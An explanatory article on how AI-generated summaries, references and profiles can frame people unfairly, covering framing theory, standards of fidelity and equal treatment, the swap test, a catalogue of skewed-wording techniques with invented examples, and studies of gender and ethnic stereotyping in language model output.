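# Biased and unfair framing of people in AI-generated text, and how reviewers detect and correct it

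## What makes a description of a person biased or unfair?

Large language models are computer systems trained on large amounts of text that write by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Organisations use them to draft summaries, references, profiles, case notes and news copy about people. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) describes how care services in the US and UK already use them to condense case notes. Even when every fact in such a text is true, its framing can be unfair to the person it describes. Framing is the choice of which facts about a person to include, stress or link, and which words to use.

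Take an invented case. Joan Hewitt drives a school bus, and her manager wants a short summary of her file for an annual review. The file is the source record, meaning the notes, article, transcript or other material behind a text about a person. It shows that Hewitt has driven for the company for six years. In March she missed two shifts while her son was in hospital, and she phoned in both times. In May she reported soft brakes; a mechanic found a fault and repaired it. One parent complained that she was abrupt. She is a single mother and takes medication for depression, and the company's doctor has passed her as fit to drive. Here is one summary:

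> Joan Hewitt has driven for the company for six years. She missed two shifts in March while her son was in hospital, and phoned in both times. In May she reported a brake fault, which a mechanic confirmed and repaired. One parent complained that she was abrupt.

And here is another:

> Joan Hewitt is a single mother who takes medication for depression. She missed two shifts in March. In May she complained about her vehicle, and a parent has complained about her manner.

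Nothing in the slanted summary is false, but a manager who read only it would probably picture an unreliable employee with troubles at home, and would not know that she had caught a brake fault on a school bus.

### Framing

The usual definition of framing comes from communication research. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defined it as selecting certain parts of a situation and making them more salient than the rest, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. He listed placement, repetition and culturally familiar symbols as ways to do this. The slanted summary of Hewitt uses all three. It mentions her medication in the first sentence, uses "complained" twice, and includes the phrase "single mother", which evokes an image readers already have.

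Entman also said that a frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgement and suggest a remedy. A frame need not do all four. In Hewitt's case the problem is absence, and the opening sentence hints at a cause (her home life, her health) without asserting one. The hint works only because the hospital stay is left out. Entman thought omissions could matter as much as inclusions, and warned that journalists can follow the rules of objective reporting and still convey a one-sided frame.

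Word choice can bias a description even when the selection of facts stays the same. The philosopher Bertrand Russell illustrated this on BBC radio with a mock conjugation: "I am firm. You are obstinate. He is a pig-headed fool." The quotation site WIST (2004) dates the line to 26 April 1948 and records that the *New Statesman and Nation* then ran a competition for more of them. All three people in Russell's line refuse to change their minds, and only the speaker's sympathy varies. This technique is now called emotive conjugation. A mild example is the difference between "reported a brake fault" and "complained about her vehicle". Other techniques are less obvious, such as wording that blurs who did what.

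Framing can change people's choices even when the facts stay the same. Entman's main evidence was an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the certain option was described as "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it over a gamble. When the same option was described as 400 people dying, 22% did. The choice concerned public policy, so the experiment does not measure how much a slanted reference harms the person it describes. Entman also cautioned that a frame in a text does not guarantee any influence on its readers, whose existing beliefs also affect what they notice.

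### Three standards

Someone who calls a description biased may mean that it claims more than the record supports, that it treats comparable people unequally, or that it is true but irrelevant or out of proportion. People often fail to distinguish these complaints, although each needs different evidence.

Fidelity is how closely a text matches its source record. If the summary had called Hewitt "unreliable", it would have gone beyond the file, which shows two absences, a good reason and two phone calls. Steen and Markert (2023) built their definitions on this standard in *Bias in News Summarization*. They expected an automatic summariser to reflect its input faithfully, including any bias, without amplifying that bias.

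Judging whether a description treats someone equally requires comparing it with a description of another person, real or imagined. Rickman used a formal version of this comparison called counterfactual fairness, under which a system is fair to someone if changing only that person's gender, race or other demographic detail would not change its output.

Relevance and proportion depend on the purpose of the text. The British press's Editors' Code (2026) tells journalists to leave out details of a person's race, religion, sexual orientation, illness or disability unless "genuinely relevant to the story". Omitting details can also be unfair, and the UK broadcasting regulator, Ofcom (2017), asks broadcasters to take reasonable care not to omit material facts in a way that is unfair to an individual. Ofcom's *Section seven* (2021) adds that these rules concern how broadcasters treat the people directly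 affected by a programme, not what the audience sees or hears. On that view, a slanted description is unfair to its subject regardless of its effect on the audience.

Disproportionate emphasis is harder to identify than an irrelevant detail, because no single fact is out of place. In *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), a study of AI-generated summaries of people's life stories, psychologists found that the models did not identify emotionally important events and emphasize them appropriately. Larger models did not necessarily do better.

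A text can fail any one of these standards and meet the other two. Suppose the bus company's software writes "unreliable" about every driver, man or woman, who misses two shifts. The word is relevant, because attendance matters in a review, and it is applied equally, but it is not accurate for Hewitt, whose file does not support it. Or suppose the software accurately lists every driver's medication. The list is accurate and treats drivers equally, but it is irrelevant because the doctor has already passed them as fit.

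The parent's complaint is a less obvious case. One complaint in a year is minor enough that a fair writer might include it or leave it out. But if the software includes such complaints for women and omits them for men, women are described less favorably, even though each summary is accurate and defensible on its own.

The standards can also conflict. Steen and Markert discuss a rival view on which a fair summariser should give all groups equal representation. But in the two collections of news articles they examined, 62% and 74% of the gendered words were male, so a summariser that represented men and women equally would have to depart from its sources. They showed why the choice of standard matters by simulating some crude summarisers on one of the collections. One picked three sentences at random. Another, sexist by design, chose the sentences with the most male words in sports stories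 and those with the most female words in family stories. The sexist summariser was only 2 percentage points off an even split between the sexes, while the random one was 15 points off. When measured against the gender balance of the articles themselves, the sexist one was 10 points off and the random one 2.

The choice of standard therefore decides which system looks biased. Even the better standard was flawed, because counting words in ordinary articles cannot distinguish a biased writer from unbalanced material. Another summariser ignored gender but took more sentences from sports stories than from family ones. It came out 14 points off, worse than the sexist summariser, only because sports stories mention more men.

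### The swap test

To avoid this problem, a reviewer can run a swap test, changing only a person's name, gender or other identity detail and checking whether the description changes. Joan Hewitt becomes John Hewitt and "she" becomes "he", while the absences, the brakes and the abruptness stay the same. If the two summaries keep differing in the same direction, the difference comes from the model.

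Two sorts of difference can turn up. Inclusion bias is a difference in which facts a text reports about comparable people: the parent's complaint appears for Joan and not for John. Linguistic bias is a difference in the words for the same facts: John "reported a brake fault" and Joan "complained about her vehicle". (Some researchers use the first term more narrowly. For Steen and Markert it concerns whether a person gets a mention at all, and *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) likewise treats it as a matter of whose voices are heard, separate from whether a summary distorts what they said.)

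Rickman found both sorts in summaries of real care records. He made male and female versions of notes on 617 older people in London and ran them through several models. Google's Gemma, a 2024 model, summarised one man's hospital stay as involving "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", but its summary of the female version mentioned only "subsequent health complications". This is inclusion bias, because the woman's summary omits the diagnoses. In another pair, the man was "unable to meet his needs at home" and the woman "requires assistance with daily living activities", which is closer to linguistic bias. Meta's Llama 3, however, showed no significant gender differences on the same records.

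The gaps came from what the summaries of women left out, and hardly any came from invented details. Rickman checked all the summaries for 54 medical terms, which gave about 1.6 million chances for a made-up diagnosis, and found 18. A checker who compared a woman's summary with her record line by line would have found no false statement in it.

Unequal treatment is usually invisible in a single text. A reader with one passage and its record can see that "unreliable" has no support, or that a diagnosis has no bearing on a driving review. But to know whether the model would have written the same sentence about John, the reader needs John's summary and probably many others, because a model can word the same record differently on different runs. Rickman's analysis covered 29,616 summaries.

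There are exceptions. Steen and Markert ran male and female versions of news articles through BART, an older summariser, and one summary of a female version called Melissa Levin the company's "first female executive". The article did not say this, and the summary of the male version did not mention gender. The invented phrase is unfaithful to the article, and it also comes close to revealing the unequal treatment on its own, since hardly anyone writes "first male executive". The phrase is also a compliment, which shows that unfair framing need not be hostile.

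### How a model writes, and who checks it

A language model generates text by repeatedly estimating how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is, given the text so far, and adding one. These likelihoods come from patterns in the training text, including associations between groups and traits. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) illustrates the result with two sentences, "She daydreams about being a doctor" and "He pursues his dream of being a doctor." Both are good English, but only the man seems to be working toward becoming a doctor.

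Readers therefore can't judge whether a description is fair by how fluent it is. Prose reads smoothly when its words usually appear together, and the words in stereotyped phrases very often do. Lin and Li note that developers have made openly prejudiced output rare, and that the remaining bias often takes reflection and reasoning to detect.

A good overall impression is a poor guide even to accuracy. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examined summaries that human annotators had judged faithful to their sources. Five language models acting as judges all flagged at least one sentence as unsupported in 2% to 40% of these summaries, depending on the test collection. A person rechecked small samples of the flagged sentences and found that between half and nine tenths were real errors.

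Reviewers are the people responsible for checking a generated text for biased or unfair descriptions, before or after it is used. They include editors, clinicians, social workers and managers. Checking whether a summary is faithful requires the full record, which reviewers often don't have time to read. Rickman points out that care records can span decades, and services want summaries because practitioners cannot read everything.

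### Differences that belong in the text

People can be described differently and still be treated equally. Rickman excluded records that mentioned domestic violence or a history of mastectomy from his swap test, because changing the pronouns would have made the situations no longer comparable. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes fair differentiation from harmful prejudice and argues that fairness research has tended to confuse the two. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models that it reviewed, 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. But a model that gives the same answer for every group would be wrong about the US military draft, which has applied to men and not women, and about a shop that bans headwear, which can refuse a job candidate's baseball cap but may have to accommodate a hijab.

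Models still make this mistake. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute it to a shortcut models take when they must decide both whether a group difference matters and what follows from it, which is to treat everyone alike. When the researchers made the models answer the two questions in turn, the models recognized relevant differences better than under any rival method in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. The tests used multiple-choice questions about groups, and some of the "correct" answers depend on contested value judgments, including about affirmative action, so the results are only loosely relevant to a case note about one person.

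Still, the order of the questions works well enough for a reviewer, who can ask first whether the person's identity matters to the text's purpose and, if it does, what the reader needs to know about it. The *APA 7 Bias Free Language Guidelines* (2025), a university handout on the American Psychological Association's writing rules, gives similar advice: writers should focus only on relevant characteristics, yet "acknowledge relevant differences that do exist". Joan Hewitt's medication doesn't belong in her annual review, but the doctor's report on her fitness to drive has to include it, and a summary of that report would be misleading without it.

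## What forms does skewed wording take?

The slanted summary of Joan Hewitt's file used only a few of the dozens of techniques that researchers have catalogued. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 38 ways a language model can favour one side of politics while sounding neutral, grouped into seven categories. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) also lists 38 types, which the researchers compiled by reading news sentences and adding a type whenever a biased sentence fitted none of the existing ones. *Entity Framing and Role Portrayal in the News* (Mahmoud, Xie and colleagues, 2025) catalogues the roles in which news stories cast people, such as victim or traitor.

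All three teams studied politics and news, so a catalogue for references and case notes also needs to draw on psychology and research on recommendation letters. In each invented pair of examples, the "before" version keeps to the record and the "after" version skews it.

### Loaded nouns and adjectives

Skewed wording can replace a specific fact about a person with a label. For example, "Tranter has used heroin for nine years and comes to the clinic every week" might become "Tranter, a long-term drug addict, comes to the clinic every week."

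Both versions report the drug use, but "drug addict" defines Tranter by it, and many readers will take the phrase as blame. Medical researchers call this stigmatising language, meaning wording that marks a person as blameworthy, unreliable or lesser because of a condition they have or a group they belong to.

A single term can shift opinion. Menzner and Leidner cite a study which found that after the Associated Press news agency dropped the term "illegal immigrant", people whose local media relied on the agency became less supportive of restrictive immigration policies.

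Word choice was also the most common type in Menzner and Leidner's count, appearing in 58% of a sample of 155 biased sentences. That figure probably overstates how common it is, because most of their collection came from sentences that their detection software had already flagged, and software finds loaded words more easily than missing facts.

### One act turned into a trait

> Before: Reade shouted at a colleague during the stocktake on 4 June.
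>
> After: Reade is aggressive towards colleagues.

The first version describes one afternoon, while the second leads the reader to expect more shouting.

The linguistic category model, a scale from psychology, ranks descriptions of people by how abstract they are. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* illustrates it with four sentences. "A hits B" describes an act that anyone present could see, "A hurts B" covers a whole class of acts, "A hates B" describes a state of mind, and "A is aggressive" describes a trait, without a time or place. At each step the reader learns more about A's supposed character and less about what happened. The description also becomes harder to check, because a witness can confirm that A hit B, but nobody can confirm in the same way that A is aggressive.

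Describing a single act as a character trait can also flatter, as when someone who stays late at the office one evening is called "dedicated". How strongly this wording affects readers is less certain. *An inconclusive study comparing the effect of concrete and abstract descriptions* notes that earlier research had not settled whether abstract or concrete words have more influence when information contradicts what readers already believe.

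### Agentic and communal verbs

> Before: Boulos led the clinic's move to electronic records and trained eleven staff.
>
> After: Boulos supported the clinic's move to electronic records and patiently helped eleven staff.

Agentic words present a person as acting, leading and achieving, while communal words present them as warm, helpful and cooperative. *Can AI Mitigate Bias in Writing Letters of Recommendation?* gives "confident" and "ambitious" as examples of agentic words and "caring" and "nurturing" as examples of communal words. If a text describes the leader of a project only in communal words, readers may assume that somebody else ran it.

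Communal words are compliments, which makes them awkward to object to, but *Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia* found that communal descriptions were associated with less favourable hiring decisions. Writing that a project's leader "supported" it would probably pass a check against the record, since anyone who leads a project also supports it.

### "But", "despite" and the order of facts

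> Before: Price failed his first driving assessment but passed the second without a fault.
>
> After: Price passed his second driving assessment without a fault but had failed the first.

When two facts are joined by a conjunction, the reader is left thinking about whichever came last, even though the facts are the same in either order. Phan and colleagues call this undercutting by conjunction. They list a related technique, burying a point in the middle of a sentence or paragraph, where readers give it less weight.

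"Despite" can add an assumption as well as change the emphasis. The writer of "Despite being deaf, Kosik runs the company's busiest branch" probably meant to praise her, but the sentence implies that deafness would normally prevent someone from doing the job. "Kosik is deaf and runs the company's busiest branch" gives the same two facts without that assumption.

### Hiding who acted

> Before: Dunn, a security guard, pushed Leary, who fell and broke his wrist.
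>
> After: Leary sustained a broken wrist during an altercation.

The wording no longer mentions Dunn, and "altercation" suggests two men fighting. This is an accountability distortion, a change in who appears to have done what to whom, or in what appears to have caused a harm.

Phan and colleagues list two grammatical ways to leave out who acted. One is the passive voice, as in "Leary was pushed". The other is nominalisation, or turning a verb into a noun, as when "the army destroyed the town" becomes "the destruction of the town". But the skewed sentence about Leary is in the active voice, with the injured man as its subject, so a reviewer who looked only for passives would miss it. Verbs that need no actor, as in "the placement broke down" or "the gun went off", have the same effect.

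Sometimes leaving out the actor is right. If nobody saw who pushed Leary, "Leary was pushed" is the most accurate sentence available.

### Causes dropped, or moved into the person's character

Skewed wording can omit the circumstances behind a person's actions and add a judgment about the person. For example, "Aziz missed three appointments after the bus route to the clinic closed" might be rewritten as "Aziz missed three appointments and does not engage with the service." The rewrite leaves out the bus route closure and presents the missed appointments as a lack of engagement.

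Skewed wording can leave out a circumstance that helps explain someone's behavior, such as a bus route, and lead the reader to blame their attitude instead. Phan and colleagues describe an unequal version, in which a writer attributes one side's failures to personal flaws and the other side's to circumstances. Menzner and Leidner use the term "projection" for claims about someone's motives or feelings made without evidence.

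Ending the sentence after "appointments" would be milder, but many readers would still infer carelessness. A writer can also suggest a false cause by putting two true statements side by side: "Aziz started night shifts in May. Her son's school attendance fell in June." The two may be connected, but the record would have to show it, and a writer who was challenged could deny having claimed a connection.

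### Lost attribution

> Before: Marsh's former husband told the social worker that she drinks heavily. Marsh denies it.
>
> After: Marsh drinks heavily.

Lost attribution means restating a contested claim as fact when the record attributes it to a named source. The reader then can't tell that the claim came from one side of a dispute.

In a weaker form, the writer leaves the source unidentified, as in "There are concerns about Marsh's drinking." Menzner and Leidner class such unspecific references as vagueness, which they found in about a quarter of their sample.

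The verb that introduces a claim can also favor one side. If the husband "states" that Marsh drinks and Marsh "claims" that she doesn't, the writer has taken his side without saying so. Phan and colleagues treat "stated" and "noted" as lending support to a claim, and "claimed" and "insisted" as raising doubt about it. "Claimed" is reasonable for something nobody has verified, provided the writer uses it for both people.

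### Needless personal details

> Before: Bellamy has run the bakery for six years and wants to borrow £20,000 for a second oven.
>
> After: Bellamy, a Muslim mother of three, has run the bakery for six years and wants to borrow £20,000 for a second oven.

The lender wonders what religion and children have to do with an oven, and may use a stereotype to explain the connection. Irrelevant mentions of race or disability can have the same effect.

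A detail can diminish someone even if it doesn't concern a protected characteristic. *Differences in the Portrayal of Female and Male Scientists* examined how college chemistry textbooks describe Marie Curie and Linus Pauling, looking for "doubt raisers", phrases that lead a reader to question a person's ability or standing. These appeared once every 4.9 lines in the passages on Curie and once every 18.8 lines in those on Pauling. Curie's included "working in an old shed" and the disease that killed her. Most of Pauling's were caveats about his original electronegativity scale, so they at least concerned his chemistry. Two scientists are too few to show how textbooks treat women in general, but the Curie passages show how true details can together diminish a person.

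### Euphemism that hides need

> Before: Mrs Plumb cannot get out of bed without two carers and has fallen four times since March.
>
> After: Mrs Plumb needs some support with her mobility and has had the occasional fall.

A manager who reads the second version might approve a handrail. Mrs Plumb might even prefer the polite wording, but she could lose the carers because of it.

Whether euphemism favours the person it describes depends on the setting. In their catalogue of techniques, made for politics, Phan and colleagues note which side each technique favours, and they list euphemism as favouring the side described in soft words. That makes sense when a government calls a bombing an "operation", but it can mislead in a care assessment, where help depends on how serious the problem sounds and soft words can hurt the person they describe.

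### Victims, villains and heroes

Skewed wording can define a person by what was done to them and omit what they did. For example, "Sorley's husband hit her for years. In 2019 she left him, found a flat and won custody of their children" might become "Sorley, a victim of years of domestic abuse, now lives in a flat with her children." The second version leaves out who abused her and that she left him, found the flat and won custody.

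The reader still feels sympathy but now sees a woman to whom things happen. The three things Sorley did have gone.

Mahmoud and colleagues sort 22 roles like this into three groups. Protagonists include the guardian, the rebel and the underdog. Antagonists include the tyrant, the traitor and the incompetent. The innocents are the victim, the scapegoat, the exploited and the forgotten. Annotators applied these roles to more than 5,800 mentions of people, countries and organisations in 1,378 news articles on the war in Ukraine and on climate change.

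Articles can cast people in opposite roles for the same conduct. In the team's guidelines, activists who chain themselves to trees can come across as rebels in one article and as instigators, who provoke unrest, in another. A whistleblower can be portrayed as a traitor or as a "virtuous" figure. A person's role can also change partway through an article, so one sentence may not be enough to identify it.

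Even trained annotators often disagreed. Their agreement on the English articles was 0.46, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Of the innocent roles they assigned, 84% were "victim". That role is defined to include people harmed by circumstances beyond their control, which is close to how the skewed sentence presents Sorley.

### Faint and patronising praise

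> Before: Whitlock closed 41 cases last year, the most in the team.
>
> After: Whitlock is punctual, cheerful and a pleasure to have in the office.

Readers expect a reference to mention results, so if it leaves them out, they will conclude that Whitlock had none worth mentioning. Psychologists call this innuendo. As *Warmth and competence in your face!* explains, describing someone as particularly friendly can imply that they are not competent, and vice versa.

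People may use skewed wording without realizing it. In *Not yet defect-free*, an article about women in materials research, Judith Singer recalls confidential letters in which women "are nice, have children, and balance work and career". She is confident that most people who write such things believe they are helping.

In *Raising Doubt in Letters of Recommendation for Academia*, Madera, Hebl and colleagues (2018) had 305 professors evaluate letters to test how doubt raisers affect readers. A single doubt raiser lowered the evaluation, even in an otherwise positive letter. The effect was clearest for direct criticism and for hedging, such as "I assume she will be a good teacher", so the evidence that faint praise alone lowers evaluations is weaker.

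*Why so Few, Still?* quotes an example from that research: "She is unlikely to become a superstar, but she is very solid." The praise comes after the "but", which should give it more emphasis. Most readers will probably remember "superstar" anyway, so the rule about order is only a tendency.

### Selective omission

> Before: Inspectors found two faults at Garrity's nursery in 2024. She fixed both within a week, and they rated the nursery "good".
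>
> After: Inspectors found two faults at Garrity's nursery in 2024.

The reader assumes that the faults are still there.

Menzner and Leidner describe a real case in which a conservative German newspaper reported that only half of poll respondents thought the public broadcaster ARD was politically balanced, and that 22% thought it leaned left. The newspaper left out the 19% who thought ARD was conservative, and the German Press Council reprimanded it. An attentive reader could have noticed that the percentages did not add up to 100, but a reader of the sentence about Garrity has no such clue.

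Menzner and Leidner found cherry-picking in only 6% of their sample, but they acknowledge that it is hard to detect in a single sentence, so this figure is a poor measure of how common it is.

### Where the three catalogues agree and differ

The three teams agree that a description can be slanted whatever the writer's politics, and that reviewers should look for the slant in how the text treats its subject. Menzner and Leidner avoid labelling news as left or right, partly because people tend to see bias in whatever they disagree with. Mahmoud and colleagues told annotators to set aside their own sympathies.

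The two lists share many techniques, including loaded words, euphemism, vague sourcing, cherry-picking, false causes and guilt by association. Phan and colleagues also list casting, which overlaps with the work on roles, but they count it as bias only when some groups consistently get good roles and others get bad ones.

That condition reflects a deeper disagreement about what bias is. Phan and colleagues treat bias as inconsistency, arguing that someone who hates cats is not biased against them if he dislikes all animals equally. Menzner and Leidner define it as reporting that supports an existing narrative instead of giving unprejudiced coverage. The disagreement resembles the one between treating people equally and being faithful to the record, and a reviewer has reason to care about both.

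The teams also examine different amounts of text. Phan and colleagues compare a model's answers to matched questions about opposing sides, such as gun control and gun rights. Menzner and Leidner include a type of bias only if a reader can recognise it in one sentence or short passage, so they leave out bias in where an article places its facts. They have no separate type for passives or nominalisations, and the closest is "claim and blame", which covers responsibility that a writer denies or wrongly assigns. The summary of their paper mentions six families of bias, but the paper itself describes eight.

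Neither list of techniques has a separate entry for presenting a single act as a trait, for communal verbs or for faint praise, probably because both lists came out of political argument, where the issue matters more than the individual. In a job reference, these three may cause most of the harm.

The choice of category affects how much bias people find. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) gave 354 people in the United States different definitions of "linguistic bias" and asked them to rate news articles for it on a scale from 1 to 6. The articles came from the same set of 300. The average rating was 3.77 among people looking for biased word choice, 3.40 among those looking for grammar that shifts or hides responsibility, and 2.97 among those looking for demeaning labels. A reviewer who thinks of bias as demeaning labels will therefore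 tend to find less of it. Making a definition longer had much less effect than changing what it covered.

### Why each technique is easy to defend, and what a word search finds

Phan and colleagues describe the techniques as "individually defensible". A writer challenged over any one of them can usually give a plausible answer, and some of these answers are correct. The table lists the answers alongside what a simple search for objectionable words would probably find.

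| Technique | What the writer could say in defence | Would a word search find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded noun or adjective | The record uses the same word | Usually |
| Act turned into a trait | A summary has to generalise | Only if the trait is on the list |
| Communal verb | It is a compliment, and she did help | No, unless the list includes praise |
| "But", "despite" and order | Both facts are there | No, these words are everywhere |
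| Hidden actor | The injury is what matters here | No |
| Dropped or moved cause | There was no room for the background | Rarely |
| Lost attribution | The source is in the file | No |
| Needless personal detail | It is true | It may find the detail but cannot judge its relevance |
| Euphemism | It is kinder | No, the words are mild |
| Casting in a role | She really was a victim | Sometimes |
| Faint praise | Every word is positive | No |
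| Selective omission | No summary includes everything | No, there is no word to find |

Some detectors still use word lists. The news-bias detector in *MABPD* (2026) matches articles against 793 loaded terms and also uses language models to look for framing and unsupported claims. A list is quick and would probably catch "drug addict", but it would also flag "aggressive" in a note about an aggressive cancer and "addict" in a patient's own account of himself.

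A longer list would not solve the problem. "Supported" and "cheerful" belong in many fair references, and reviewers would soon ignore a search that flagged every use. No list could catch omission, because the skewed sentence about Garrity appears word for word in the fair version.

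## Which people do language models describe differently, and why?

The care summaries that Rickman tested were based on long records, but many requests give the model almost no information about the person. For example, a manager might enter only an employee's name and job title and ask for a reference, so the model has to supply nearly everything else. The details it adds often vary with the person's gender, race, age or income.

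In most studies of such short prompts, models use warmer and less commanding language for women than for men. They also tend to give poor, immigrant and Jewish characters stereotypical lives. There are substantial exceptions. In some tasks, models favour women and ethnic minorities, and a study of German résumés found no broad difference in tone between men's and women's. The causes are much less certain than the differences.

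### Reference letters, biographies and reviews

Reference letters were an obvious place to start looking for bias, since psychologists had already found gendered wording in human-written ones. In 2023, Yixin Wan and colleagues had language models write letters for men and women, some from a short prompt and some from a paragraph about the person's life and career. They found gender bias in the letters and measured part of it with a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. The classifier was weak, sorting only 66% of single sentences correctly.

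Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, built a better one. They took sentences from biographies, had ChatGPT rewrite each sentence once in agentic and once in communal language, and asked two people to check the labels. After training on the resulting collection of 3,724 sentences, their classifier labelled 91.69% of test sentences correctly. Matching words against lists of agentic and communal terms managed 46.65%. In one of their examples a male athlete is "always pushing himself to the limit" and a female athlete "enjoys sharing her love for dance", and the word lists register nothing in either sentence. (The test sentences also came from ChatGPT, so the classifier may do worse on ordinary prose.)

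Wan and Chang then gave 5,400 short prompts to three models: the 2023 version of ChatGPT and small versions of Llama 3 and Mistral. The prompts asked for biographies, reviews of professors and reference letters, and varied the person's gender, race and occupation or department. For each text, they subtracted the percentage of communal sentences from the percentage of agentic ones. All three models used more agentic language for men. In the reviews that ChatGPT and Llama 3 wrote, Black professors had the lowest scores of any racial group, and Black women had the lowest of all.

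Wan and Chang also conclude that models show more gender bias than human writers, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The human-written biographies and student reviews they compared also favoured men. The models' gap was clearly larger in the reviews. In the biographies, a model had the widest gap, but the contrast with human writing was less pronounced. They had no human baseline for letters because they could find no large public collection of human-written letters. They used letters that models had written from fuller biographies in the 2023 study.

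The gender gap was much smaller in letters written from a full paragraph of biography than in letters written from a short prompt. The two sets covered different people, so this was not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a model relies on stereotypes partly because it has little other information.

### Invented people

In *StereoTales* (2026), Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues had language models invent characters and checked which traits went together. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, such as a low income or a particular religion, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. The model wrote a story of about 200 words and filled in everything else. The researchers used 79 traits, had native speakers translate the prompts into ten languages, and collected about 650,000 stories from 23 models. Three language models extracted each character's age,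 job, education and other traits from the stories. The researchers counted a link between two traits only if it was statistically significant and the second trait appeared at least twice as often as usual.

This produced 1,580 links. Many were harmless, such as those between children and being a student, or between farm work and living in the countryside. To find the harmful ones, the researchers asked 247 people in the UK whether each link reinforced a harmful stereotype. Every model produced harmful links, from about 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All 23 models disproportionately gave low-income characters little education and put non-binary characters in the arts. According to the Le Jeune and colleagues website, people who worked in business, finance or law were disproportionately Jewish in the stories of 12 models. Only three models disproportionately gave women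 administrative jobs.

Some of these links match official statistics. People with low incomes have less schooling on average, so the researchers asked about harm and real-world frequency separately. But a reference or profile describes one person, and an average is poor evidence of whether that person finished school.

Larger and more capable models did no better. Claude Opus scores 99.7% on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, yet it produced harmful associations like every other model tested. Doing well on multiple-choice questions about stereotypes evidently does not stop a model from writing stereotypes into stories.

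The harmful links that a model produced varied greatly with the language of the prompt, and about half appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. In English, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. The link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages that the stories tied to developing countries. A company that tests its model only in English would miss many of these links. The British raters probably missed some too, since they may not recognise an insult that depends on another culture.

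Occupations allow a stricter comparison because governments count actual workers. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had four models generate over 1.5 million profiles of American workers in 41 occupations and compared the profiles with official labour statistics.

The models rarely produced a realistic mix of workers. In a typical occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium each gave every profile the same gender, while the more common gender made up 99% of GPT-4's profiles and 89% of Gemini 2.5's. Some profiles followed crude stereotypes, such as Gemini's housekeepers, 99.9% of whom were Hispanic. Across the four models, the share of Black workers averaged 9 percentage points below their actual share, which is already small, so they were almost absent from many occupations.

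Other defaults contradicted the stereotype. In 27 of the 164 pairings of a model with an occupation, the model got the majority gender wrong, and in 20 of those it made women the majority. Women make up 23% of American chefs, but all four models made most chefs women. Gemini made 78% of engineers women, compared with 15% in the official figures. White workers' share was on average 31 percentage points too low. Three of the four models typically gave men and women in the same job identical salaries, although in the official statistics men typically earn $7,592 a year more.

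These figures concern who appears in a profile. They leave open whether Gemini's many women engineers "led" their projects or "supported" them.

### Messages written to men and women

Models also adjust their tone to the recipient's gender. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) ran a swap test on 13 models, with requests such as writing a message to ask "my female coworker" or "my male coworker" to trade lunch shifts. GPT-4o compared the two messages on 19 features of style, judging each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first message.

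All 13 models wrote more affectionate, polite and communal messages to women and more direct and agentic ones to men. When asked to persuade a sibling to learn a language, Llama 3.3 told a brother that it could be "a game-changer" for their careers and told a sister that it was a chance to "spend quality time together". The newer GPT-5 showed a larger gap than GPT-4.1.

Two checks support the result. Human readers of Llama 3.3's messages noticed the same difference. The judge's scores also barely changed when the researchers replaced words such as "man" and "woman" with neutral ones, so the gendered words alone do not explain the scores.

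The result is hard to interpret because these texts address people rather than describe them, and someone who types "my female coworker" may seem to be asking for a message that suits a woman. This is even more true of the study's other prompts, which asked for political arguments "targeting" a male or female audience. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1 refused so many of those prompts that the researchers dropped the three models from that part of the study.

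Results for climate campaigning were more mixed. In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large write 1,320 short messages for or against fossil fuels, each aimed at a particular gender, age group and region of the US. All three models used more certain language in messages to men, with more words like "will" and "must" and fewer like "might" and "could". But only GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 scored significantly higher for men on a combined measure of persuasive force, which also counted commands and high-agency verbs. Mistral gave more commands to women than to men, and only GPT-4o used significantly more high-agency verbs in messages to men.

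In a smaller set of messages without a theme or region, the models also used far more words like "kind" and "caring" for people over 65. That set contained only four messages per model for each age group, so this result is tentative but worth following up. Islam also concludes that adding a theme and region to the prompt widens the gaps between groups. But the smaller set had too few messages to test for certainty or persuasive force, so the study cannot show that context widened the gaps in either.

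### Where the gap disappears or reverses

*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026), a German study, found no consistent sign of the familiar gap in tone between résumés written for men and women. The researchers combined each of 30 real, anonymous profiles from a job-matching company with 40 male and female names, both German and Turkish. Five models each turned every combination into a résumé, which gave 1,200 résumés per model, and the researchers checked these against lists of agentic and communal words.

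The résumés still revealed gender. The researchers removed the names, converted words such as *Beraterin* (a female consultant) to a common form, and trained a simple classifier to guess whether each résumé had begun with a man's or a woman's name. It was right 82.5% of the time for ChatGPT, 87.7% for Gemini, and 67% for a mid-sized version of Alibaba's Qwen 3, compared with 50% for random guessing.

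Much of this came from one noun. For women's names, the models tended to use *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist. For men's names, ChatGPT more often used the gendered equivalent, *Fachmann*, and Gemini more often used *Profi*, short for a professional. Few readers would think less of someone described as a *Fachkraft*, but screening software that has learned from past hiring to prefer men could pick up the pattern even after names are removed. The study did not test whether this happens.

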